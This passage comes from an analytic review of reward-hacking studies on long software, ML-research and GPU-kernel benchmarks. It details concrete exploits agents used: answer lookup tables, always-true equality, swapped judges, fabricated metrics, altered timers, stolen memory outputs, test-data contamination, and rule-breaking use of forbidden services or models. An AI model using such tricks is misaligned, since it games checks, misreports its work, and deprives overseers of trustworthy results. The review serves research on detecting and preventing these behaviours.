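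A developer also can't get the same benefit from many short episodes. On 17 *EdgeBench* tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 on average after one continuous 12-hour run, but 36.1 when the researchers took the best of six separate two-hour runs. The long run's advantage therefore can't come only from picking the luckiest attempt. Some of it may still come from adapting to the judge, because the same judge gave the feedback and the final scores.

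Fresh seeds prevent an agent from fitting its work to one simulated world, as long as it can't discover the seeds. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, one model tried to find the private seeds by brute force and failed. Hiding a setting is less useful when it has only a few plausible values, since Gallego found that models write special code for standard sizes they can guess. If each score comes from a single game, using a new seed for every submission also makes scores depend on luck again, as in the NetHack task. Averaging over 100 games makes the noise ten times smaller but takes 100 times as much computing.

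For many tasks, the most practical approach is to give the agent generous feedback from one set of tests and take the final score from another set it has never queried. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removes the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate is still off by about 6 points. The final set is no longer fresh once someone uses its result to choose what to try next.

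## Do longer software tasks bring more reward hacking?

Held-out tests can also show how far a program's visible score overstates its quality. In 2026 researchers applied them to projects of 1,500 to 110,000 lines and found that visible scores overstated quality more for the larger projects. But most of the gap came from faults that the visible tests missed rather than from deliberate cheating, and the larger projects also had far fewer tests for their size. Two other 2026 studies counted attempts to cheat. One found a higher rate in longer chains of tasks, though on little data. The other found attempts in about one in seven very long episodes, but none of the attempts earned the score.

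### Visible features, hidden combinations

The projects come from *SpecBench*, a set of 30 tasks from the company Weco AI in which agents write whole programs, from a parser for the data format JSON to an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification, some skeleton code and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The held-out tests combine features, such as a query that joins two tables and then groups the result. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests, which shows that the tasks are possible.

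Let $s_{\text{val}}$ be the share of visible tests that a program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of held-out tests. The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}.$$

A program that passes 98 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the held-out ones has a gap of 38 points.

The researchers ran agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models about 2,000 times. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to revise its work and tracked the visible scores. Those scores came close to 100 percent for both weak and strong models, while the held-out scores varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and held-out scores, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by 27 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was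 21 points for reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines.

This relationship is loose, since program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). The slope describes the worst runs. The average gap also grew, but the paper gives no slope for it.

### Fewer tests per line

The number of visible tests hardly changes with the size of the program. Dividing it by the average number of lines gives the last column here:

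| Length of reference program | Average lines | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 10 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | 5 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 1 |

(The paper's full list has 31 tasks, not 30, but gives nearly the same ratios.)

If the number of tests is constant, a program with ten times as many lines has a tenth as many tests per line. The 28 points could come from length, thinner testing, or both, and the trend alone can't separate them. Thin testing isn't limited to long projects. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 28.5 percent of 49 sampled bug-fixing tasks accept a wrong fix.

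Longer tasks also differ from shorter ones in other ways. Seven of the nine shortest tasks use Python, and all the longest use C or Go. C programs can crash from memory errors that Python prevents, and they usually need more lines for the same function. Agents also didn't get proportionally more time for longer tasks, since each step could last ten minutes (twenty for compilers) whether they were writing a 1,500-line parser or a 110,000-line kernel. Rushed programs may well have more faults in untested code.

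An experiment on a few of the tasks comes closer to an answer because it changes the tests but not the program's size. The researchers added visible tests that combine features, then added more of them at about the difficulty of the held-out tests. If thin testing were the only cause, the gap should have shrunk on every task. It shrank from 35 to 9 points on an SQL database, but it grew by 25 points on a C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. The researchers conclude that more tests help an agent that could build the combinations but had no signal to do so. When the combinations are too hard for the agent, extra tests can widen the gap, as they did on the compiler.

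Even the database result is less clear than it looks, because the gap between visible and held-out scores also shrinks when the visible score falls. For example, a program might pass all its visible tests and 65 percent of the held-out ones. If someone then added visible tests hard enough to lower its visible score to 74 percent, the gap would fall from 35 to 9 points without any improvement in the program. The database also has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points, so in a single run the whole improvement would amount to about three tests.

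Comparing certain pairs of tasks could help separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of visible tests. The SQL database and a Game Boy emulator both have reference programs of about 30,000 lines, but the database has 15 visible tests and the emulator has 50. A better experiment would be to add visible tests in proportion to each program's length and check whether the trend remains.

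### Gaming or ordinary bugs?

One run in *SpecBench* is plainly reward hacking. The agent was supposed to write a C compiler. Instead it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. That program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The outer program chose the table over the real compiler because it compared only their scores on the visible tests.

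Such cases are rare. Much more often, an agent writes each feature separately and the features don't work together. In one typical case, a database program's code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. The program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. The researchers say this was not deliberate.

Even honest work should produce some gap, because a test that combines features is harder to pass. Suppose every feature in a program works alone, but one pair in ten fails in combination. The program passes all the visible tests. A held-out test with three features involves three pairs, so if the faults are independent, the program passes with probability $0.9^3$, or 73 percent, and the gap is 27 points. The gap is the same for 10 features as for 100, even though 100 features form 110 times as many pairs. The growing number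 of combinations therefore doesn't explain the trend by itself. Either a larger share of pairs must fail in larger programs, which is plausible when code written at different times has to share data, or the held-out tests must combine more features.

Differences between models also point toward bugs. The researchers ranked models by MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, and the weaker ones had larger gaps. They passed nearly as many visible tests as the stronger models but fewer held-out tests. If the gap mostly measured skill at finding exploits, one might expect the reverse. (It isn't a decisive argument, since a weak model also has more to gain from cheating. GPT-5 nano cheated on the train puzzles mostly when it couldn't solve them.)

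For comparison, a compiler that no agent had tuned to the *SpecBench* tests passed 97.8 percent of the visible ones and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the compiler in 186,000 lines of Rust under human supervision, using a well-known suite of over 900 C programs. The compiler failed about 50 of the 299 held-out tests, nearly all of them among the 61 that require a compiler to reject an invalid program, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The C suite contained only valid programs, so nothing had prompted the model to write those checks.

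The researchers count this as reward hacking too, because the model optimized for an incomplete test suite. That definition would also cover most human-written software, which is developed against incomplete tests as well. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, is more cautious about a similar measure in *Investigating reward hacking*. Its researchers compared a weak grader with a stronger one during training and found that many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak grader's tests had missed.

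Bugs that the visible tests miss still count toward the exploitable surface, so the trend supports the claim that larger programs have a larger one, at least when testing doesn't increase with program size. It is weak evidence about whether agents try to cheat more often on larger programs.

### More revisions of the same program

Length can also mean more rounds of work on one task, and in *SpecBench* more rounds didn't close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew later in the search, and the gap in the worst runs often widened. This is a fairer test of length than comparing different programs, because the program and its tests stay the same. However, a coding agent that already passes nearly all the visible tests has few failing ones left to guide it, and the outer program can keep choosing versions that pass one more visible test but break something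 else.

The same team found a steeper rise in an earlier study, which the paper reprints. Three models tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips, each for 100 steps. The visible score was the speed of the program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model with the program built in. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the program was faster alone but the training wasn't. The share of such results rose from 26.4 percent at step 10 to 57.8 percent at step 100.

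Some of these results surely come from honest work. If a program takes up 1 percent of the training time, making it twice as fast speeds up training by only half a percent, which can easily be too small to distinguish from noise. The share also starts low partly because an agent that hasn't yet made anything faster can't be counted as hacking. As more attempts succeed in isolation, the count can rise without any change in how the agents work.

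### Chains of up to seven steps

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examines what agents do rather than how well their programs perform. The four task families are building a data pipeline, investigating a fault through logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a damaged dataset. Each family has six steps. An agent may get a single step or a chain of up to seven, where later steps depend on earlier results. A grader the agent cannot access recomputes the results, and fixed rules search the record of the run for exploits.

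The "exploit rate" counts every run that attempts an exploit, whether or not the attempt earns the score. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. The honest method takes about eight commands, but o3 found a file of precomputed answers next to the log and copied it in two commands. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the script that checks submissions, saw that the script only required the evaluation numbers to be present, and made them up. The outside grader caught this. Where models display their reasoning, they explicitly justify 72 percent of the exploits, often as a way to save time.

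Across 13 models, reward hacking rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rates were low in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four steps, jumped to a mean of 8.1 percent at five, and then levelled off.

Thaman attributes the jump to the content of step 5. In steps 1 to 4, an agent can check its own output, for example by counting rows. Step 5 is the first whose grader uses data or limits that the agent can't inspect, such as a hidden set of examples for the trained model. If this is right, the agent cheats more because it can no longer tell whether honest work will pass, and a chain of ten checkable steps might show no jump. The levelling-off fits this explanation. If each step carried the same independent risk, the rate would keep rising with length, and a rate of 8.1 percent at five steps would imply 3.3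 percent at two and 11.2 percent at seven.

But chains of much simpler tasks, such as validating dates or comparing version numbers, show a similar trend at lower rates, reaching 2.3 percent at five steps. These chains have nothing like step 5 of the harder tasks. If their rate also jumps at step 5, the explanation is wrong, but if it only rises gradually, length has some effect of its own.

There may be too little data to tell whether longer tasks bring more reward hacking. Each of the 13 models attempted five chains of each length, for a total of 65 chains per length. A rate of 8.1 percent is therefore about five chains, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3 to 17 percent. Five chains across four model families also average little more than one per family, which is weak support for Thaman's finding that the jump is consistent across families.

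### Harder steps, same length of chain

Each step also has a hard version, with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. The median honest solution takes 23 commands instead of 12. The attempt rate was higher on the hard versions for all 13 models:

| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
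| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The small increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to produce 13 increases out of 13. Thaman argues that both versions offer the same exploits, so only the honest work got harder. If so, the result is good evidence about the models' choices, though it doesn't separate difficulty from length, because the hard versions also take more steps. But the hard versions also contain more decoys, which the paper elsewhere lists among the information a well-protected environment should hide, so the agents may have had more to exploit.

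The benchmark's protected environment removes files that aren't part of the task, randomizes some intermediate results, verifies each step, and puts the grader's files where the agent can't change them. Each of these four changes alone lowered the overall attempt rate from 6.5 percent to between 3.8 and 5.2 percent. Together they lowered it to 0.8 percent, somewhat below the 1.3 percent expected if the separate reductions multiplied. The agents still completed about as many tasks, 82.8 percent compared with 83.2 percent without the changes.

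That last result suggests that few successes had depended on exploits. This isn't always true. When Cursor blocked access to published fixes in its bug-fixing test, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. But in the benchmark's four families, simple precautions mattered more than any difference in length. The drop from 6.5 to 0.8 percent happened on the same kinds of tasks, with the same models.

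### Sibling models and some numbers that don't add up

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 attempted an exploit in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. All of their later training differed, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. But because both models faced the same tasks, the difference must come from the models rather than the number of exploits available.

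The paper's margins of error fit about 275 observations per model, which is what 40 six-step instances and 35 chains would provide. With that many observations, V3's rate of 0.6 percent is about two exploits and R1-Zero's 13.9 percent is about 38, a difference far too large for chance. But the paper also reports rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent for V3 in each of the four families. Two exploits can't occur in four families, and even one exploit in a family's 60 or 70 observations would be a rate of about 1.5 percent.

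The figures for the environments are also hard to reconcile. The 13 models' rates average 4.6 percent, but the reported overall rate for the unprotected environment is 6.5 percent. Perhaps the larger number includes some hard versions. These discrepancies don't undermine the large differences between the sibling models or between the protected and unprotected environments, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of one or two points.

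The rules that detect exploits may also miss some. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had marked as clean and found no exploits. A sample that small can't rule out a true rate of up to about 6 percent, as high as many of the measured rates.

### Attempts that earned nothing

The episodes in *SWE-Marathon* are orders of magnitude longer. Each of its 20 tasks would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. The tasks include rewriting the cluster-management system Kubernetes in another language and building a working copy of the chat service Slack. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software tried each task five times, for a total of 1,300 episodes. The average episode used 27.2 million tokens (the median was 7.6 million), most of them from rereading earlier material. No combination solved more than 30 percent of the tasks.

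After each episode, a language model read the record and the submitted work and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant the agent had done something exploit-like, such as probing the grader or drafting a way around it. A score of 0.85 or more meant the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass.

| Model | Episodes | With an attempt | With a submitted bypass | Bypasses that earned the score |
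|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 57 | 52 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 55 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,300 | 179 (13.8%) | 132 (10.2%) | 0 |

GPT-5.5 nearly always submitted a bypass once it had started on one, while the two Claude models combined submitted only 2 of the 19 they attempted. The agent program running the model also mattered. In a closer study of failed episodes on ten of the tasks, reward hacking accounted for 57 percent of GPT-5.5's failures with one agent program and 24 percent with another.

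Agents turned to exploits at very different points. One decided after about 25 steps that it couldn't rewrite Kubernetes honestly, and made the build process replace the tests with thousands of empty ones. Another, which was writing a C compiler, gave up on some features around step 513 and produced the expected outputs directly. A third did substantial honest work on an interpreter for web programs before writing a "validator", around step 1,505, that recognized the test cases instead of checking the rules. The validator exploit could hardly have occurred in a 20-step episode, but the Kubernetes agent turned to its exploit only about five steps beyond that length.

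A long run doesn't have to tempt an agent, though. In one of the ten tasks, the agent must match up the proteins in two biological networks, and the grader checks that the matching is complete and computes its quality from a formula. Of 61 failures on this task, 29 were timeouts and none was reward hacking. On another task, writing a tool that analyzes Java code, agents had a large collection of expected responses to imitate, and 25 of 61 failures were reward hacking. Both tasks are long, but the network task leaves much less room between the score and the goal. (The pattern isn't perfect. A rewrite of a network-drawing program, also with many outputs to imitate, had one case in 51 failures.)

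### Why none of the bypasses worked

Before release, the team had agents try to cheat on the tasks and fixed 12 exploits the agents found. During scoring, the grader adds hidden tests and checks whether the agent has altered the tools that run them. In the web interpreter task, the grader also rebuilds the testing program from the original specification, so the validator that recognized visible cases was tested on different ones.

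Blocking the internet would have stopped few of these exploits. The clearest ones took place entirely on the agent's machine, in the build scripts, test programs and stored files that a large project needs. This supports the idea that longer projects offer more places to attack. But the additional weak points didn't lead to more undeserved scores, because the defenses had grown as well.

None of the 132 submitted bypasses succeeded, but the true success rate could still be around 2 percent. A bigger uncertainty is that the audit looks for much the same signs as the grader's defenses, such as altered tools and copied answers. An exploit that left no such signs, such as fitting a program closely to the visible tests, could have earned the score and been counted as honest work. *SWE-Marathon* acknowledges that its rates are minimums for this reason.

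The attempts used less than half the tokens of honest runs, but the bypasses received no reward, so a training algorithm would not have reinforced them here. A weaker grader could have rewarded all 132 submissions. Because even the best combination honestly solved fewer than 30 percent of the tasks, those submissions would then have made up a large share of what the algorithm learned from.

The study has no short tasks for comparison, so it can't show whether 13.8 percent is high for tasks of that length. Comparing it with the 4.6 percent average in Thaman's benchmark would be misleading, because the models, graders and definition of an attempt differ. The older o3 alone reached 11.8 percent on tasks that take about a dozen commands.

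### Long projects without published rates

Two other long benchmarks, both from Epoch AI, might eventually help answer this question. *FrontierSWE (v2)* has 34 tasks in software, science and AI research, with up to 20 hours for each run. In *MirrorCode*, agents must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code, and one run lasted 19 days. Neither page reports how often agents tried to cheat, but *SWE-Marathon* notes that both benchmarks' creators documented reward hacking during runs, including attempts to evade the grader and to retrieve the original code in FrontierSWE.

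MirrorCode isolates agents from the internet and the original code, and uses held-out tests so that a table of stored outputs won't pass. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild one of the programs, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The toolkit is about as long as the programs in the middle group of *SpecBench*, but MirrorCode's visible and hidden tests both run the whole program and compare its output with the original's.

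The toolkit is public, so the model may have seen its code in training. But Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they apparently had, so memorization probably doesn't explain all the successes. The results also come from the best versions, not typical ones. Still, they show that a 16,000-line program can pass almost every test without a wide gap between its scores on the visible and hidden tests.

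## What shortcuts do agents take in machine-learning research and data science?

In machine-learning research, an agent may choose the data, run the training, take the measurements and write the report, whereas in most software projects it writes the program and someone else writes the tests. The agent can cheat or make mistakes at any of these research stages. Researchers have found reward hacking in as few as 1 percent of runs on such work, or fewer, and in as many as half, or more. The rates differ partly because agents could see more of the grader in some studies than in others, and partly because only some researchers counted careless mistakes as hacking.

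These agents are also hard to confine. NIST points out that agents under evaluation can often run code or reach the internet, which gives them very flexible ways to exploit a loophole. A research agent has to run code, and it usually gets internet access to download data and models.

### One project, from data to report

Suppose an agent has ten hours to turn a raw language model into one that writes good Python functions, make it run fast, and report the result. There is a shortcut at every stage, and an honest agent could make much the same mistake by accident:

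| Stage | Shortcut | Careless version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Train on the test questions | Download a dataset that happens to contain them |
| Splitting data | Look up test answers through matching training examples | Split at random, so that near-copies land on both sides |
| Choosing a model | Submit a model that someone else has trained | Load the wrong one of two models with similar names |
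| Timing | Hide work from the clock | Forget to wait until the chip has finished |
| Selecting a result | Train with many random seeds and report only the best | Choose the best on the test set and never check it on fresh data |
| Reporting | Invent a number | Copy a number from an outdated run |

Having matching examples in both the training and test sets is a form of leakage, meaning the model gets information about the test answers that it wouldn't have in real use.

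Reporting only the score from the best random seed can mislead even when that score is accurate. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, as with repeated submissions, so it overstates how well the method performs.

The score alone can't show whether a fault was deliberate. Researchers need other evidence, such as a rule that the agent acknowledged and then broke, or code that has no innocent purpose. Invented results are sometimes easy to classify. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up evaluation numbers in Thaman's benchmark just after reading the script that checked only whether the numbers were there.

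### METR's study of o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, was an important early study because it counted hacks by a leading model on tasks not designed to provoke them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, ran OpenAI's o3 on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a collection of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. METR had already tested the tasks on people and agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult.

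Agents hacked their rewards in 0.7 percent of the HCAST runs and about 30 percent of the RE-Bench runs, more than 43 times as often.

On the most hackable RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the resulting weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) nearly the same. The grader times the script and compares the weights with those from the original script. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* explains that an agent can copy the original weights and skip the training.

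Other cheats were more elaborate. In a task about writing a fast program for a graphics chip, o3's program searched the running grader for the already computed correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the chip. In another run, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison with the right answer came out true. When it had to build a system for solving programming-contest problems, it replaced the function that judges solutions with one that always reports success. Its script then printed an effectively invented accuracy of 100 percent.

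METR offers several possible reasons for the 43-fold difference. On RE-Bench, the model can read the entire scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also prompt the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and METR used different software to run the agents. METR didn't vary these factors separately, so we can't conclude that the difference arose because the tasks involve research.

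METR also searched the two collections differently. RE-Bench scores can be implausibly high, so METR inspected the runs with the most suspicious scores. Where it found cheating, it read every run in that family of tasks and found many failed attempts to cheat. HCAST scores stop at 1, so a successful cheat looks like any other pass. For HCAST, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and people reviewed the ones it flagged. If that method missed half of the HCAST cases, the true ratio would be about 21 instead of 43.

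Both methods miss cases. METR compared them on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model-based monitor found four hacks and the search for high scores found three, with two in common. If the methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$, of which they found five. But they probably miss some of the same hacks, since both would tend to miss a hack that raises the score only a little and that the agent never describes. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

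To find out whether o3 knew it was cheating, METR asked it whether its plan followed the user's intention. For the graphics-chip cheat, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably said its actions were fine. METR left one RE-Bench task out of the count because o3 might have forgotten which operations the rules allowed. It did count runs in which o3 searched for contest answers to copy, even though there were none.

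METR also added various instructions to the prompt of the fine-tuning task and ran o3 20 times with each. Rogero reproduces the rates, which correspond to these counts:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
| Please do not cheat | 16 |
| Please do not reward hack | 14 |
| The script will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

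None of the wordings in the table came close to stopping o3. Differences of two or three runs could easily be chance, so the table can't show that one wording helps or that another backfires. METR counted plans in o3's first reply, not finished hacks. It knows of only one such hack by the people who had tried its tasks, although it paid them for high scores. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them.

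### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small research project to run from start to finish. Each agent got a base model (one that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions), a test to improve the model's score on, one graphics chip, internet access and ten hours. There were four base models and seven tests, and the leading agents tried each combination three times, for 84 runs per agent. The rules forbade training on test data, changing the evaluation code and using any other model. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average score of 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the base models and 51.1 percent for their developers' own instruction-tuned versions.

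After each run, an agent based on GPT-5.1 Codex read the code and judged whether the run had used forbidden data or a forbidden model. Flagged runs got the base model's score. In the later rounds of testing, the judge raised 23 flags for contaminated training data, 12 of them against Claude Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 received 12 contamination flags across its 84 runs, a rate of 14 percent, but the flags were unevenly spread. Eight involved HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions that accounted for only 12 of the runs. No flags involved SmolLM3, one of the four base models. If no run was flagged twice, Opus 4.6 contaminated eight of its nine HumanEval runs with the other three models, but only four of its 72 runs on other tests.

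Some of the contamination was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test GPQA, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. Opus 4.6 put test problems into data it labelled synthetic, in one case changing only the function names. It also looked up which questions its model had failed on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, and wrote training examples for those failures. In a subtler case, it used a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, which a researcher could easily do without knowing.

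One agent, Kimi K2.5, submitted the developer's finished version of the model in place of its own after its training had repeatedly produced garbage. It admitted the swap in a comment in its script. Claude once considered a similar swap but reread its instructions and kept to the base model.

The judge is instructed to determine whether contamination happened, not whether the agent knew about it, so the evidence of intent comes from what the agents wrote. A comment about overfitting to the test is hard to explain as an accident, and so is renaming copied functions. An accident is more plausible for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which repeatedly trained on the BFCL test data. That data is published under the label "train", and Rank and colleagues report that the agent often failed to notice the problem.

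(The same agent produced one of the paper's most striking results, 89 percent on BFCL with a Google model whose official tuned version scores 67 percent. Flagged runs lose their scores, so the judge presumably cleared this one. The result still depends on the judge having caught every leak.)

In another case, the length of the run may have mattered. About two and a half hours in, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. At around hour seven, after several failed attempts at training, it used the service anyway and didn't mention the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had dropped out of the agent's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. But this is only one case, and the agent may instead have become more willing to break the rule after hours of failure.

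Rank and colleagues also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits, because the best agent had the most flags. The pattern is loose, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 cheated and finished far down the table.

Explicit rules probably prevented some cheating. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reran this set-up without the rules against specific cheats, and four of five runs on HumanEval cheated. With the rules, a two-hour run on one small model scored 5.5 percent. Without them, three such runs scored 4.3, 86.0 and 99.4 percent, and the two high scores came from cheating. An agent may well assume it can use the test data if nobody has told it not to.

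The same researchers failed to provoke any clear cheating in autoresearch, an open-source project in which an agent keeps trying to improve the training of a small language model. They tried five agents, then told them that a funding demonstration depended on the results, then set impossible targets. They attribute the lack of clear cheating to the project's detailed instructions and strict record-keeping, and also to its openness, since an agent with endless settings to adjust always has something legitimate left to try. These few runs are limited evidence against the idea that open tasks necessarily lead to more cheating.

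### Leaks planted in tables of data

For their main experiment, Prasad and colleagues built three Kaggle-style prediction tasks. Each row has 50 numbers and a target to predict. The agent is given training rows and a public test, and tries to get the best public score. A hidden test then shows whether the result holds up on data without the planted leak.

In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as a user or a device. The target for a row from source $e$ is

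$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ stands for the 50 numbers and $b_e$ is an offset peculiar to that source. A model can learn the first term from the numbers. It can't predict the offset, but it can look the offset up, because the same sources appear in the training data and the public test. The sources in the hidden test are new, so the lookup is useless there.

| Task | Planted leak | Submissions judged to be hacking |
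|---|---|---|
| Shared sources | Training and public test rows come from the same sources | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same target | 72.5% |
| Coin flips | Labels are random, so only fitting the public labels can beat 50 percent | 16.3% |

Two language models judged 180 runs for each of seven agents. They classified 57.1 percent of all runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs logged no experiment. Among the runs that logged at least one, its rate was 46.8 percent.

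The 57.1 percent includes carelessness as well as cheating. The judges were told to count a submission as hacking if it does well on the public test and badly on the hidden one, even if ordinary optimization led to it. Human researchers also make the mistake of shared-source leakage, and Prasad and colleagues cite earlier research that found it to be common in published science.

The lookup may not be a mistake. Using each patient's past results is sensible if a hospital wants predictions for patients it already knows, but worthless if it wants predictions for new ones. In half of the runs, the instructions were only to get the best score and did not mention new sources, so an agent had little reason to think that the lookup was wrong.

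The other half are better evidence because their instructions explicitly warned against leakage, duplicates and shared sources. The rate was still 54.0 percent, compared with 60.2 percent without the warnings. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, with its rate falling from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 percentage points. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made little difference (56.3 percent with the request and 55.6 percent without).

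Another judge checked the runs that both judges had called hacking for signs that the agent was aware of the problem. For six of the seven agents, it found such signs in at least 88 percent of these runs. An agent that knows it is using duplicates may still think it has found a good method, but that excuse doesn't apply if it calls the method invalid and submits it anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7 percent of its hacking runs and submitted it anyway.

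The count is also too low in one respect. In the coin-flip task, agents often read the public test's labels to compare candidate models, although their instructions forbade this. The judges didn't count these cases if the final program contained no trace of the labels and scored near 50 percent on the hidden test.

Hacking became less common with more data, falling from 70.7 percent with 100 rows to 47.9 percent with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes honest prediction easier. Luck may also explain part of the drop for the coin flips. With 100 rows, the public test has only 20 labels, and the best of 16 sets of random guesses would get about 70 percent right. With 100,000 rows, the best set would barely exceed 50 percent.

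### Faster programs for graphics chips

Much research on reward hacking in machine learning concerns kernels, small programs that run a calculation such as multiplying matrices on a graphics chip. The standard benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 tasks. Its grader runs the agent's kernel and a reference version written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, then checks that the outputs match and compares the running times. The programs are short and the right output is precisely defined, but an agent can still exploit the way the grader measures time.

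In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI claimed that its new system wrote kernels that often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Outsiders couldn't confirm this. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then apologized and explained that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. A later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times after excluding the tasks with loopholes.

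*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a memory bug in KernelBench that worked as follows:

1. The reference program runs and leaves the correct output in the chip's memory.
2. The agent's kernel runs next, and its output gets the same stretch of memory.
3. The kernel computes only part of the output. The rest is still there from the reference program, so the check passes.

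Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists, among the most common hacks, kernels that do nothing and rely on the correct output left in memory by the reference kernel. Running the agent's kernel before the reference prevents this. But a kernel that skipped part of its output by mistake could also have passed the old grader, so a pass alone wasn't enough to tell a cheat from a bug.

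*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives a breakdown by exploit. Its developers had agents optimize kernels over several rounds, and a combination of automatic checks and a language model rejected 589 submissions, 14.5 percent of the total:

| Exploit | How it lowers the measured time | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Computes with shorter, less exact numbers than the task requires | 259 (6.4%) |
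| Altered timer | Replaces the function that reads the clock | 134 (3.3%) |
| Hidden work | Puts the calculation in a queue that the timer doesn't watch | 100 (2.5%) |
| Stored output | Saves the answer during the correctness check and returns it during timing | 67 (1.6%) |
| Others | Various | 29 (0.7%) |

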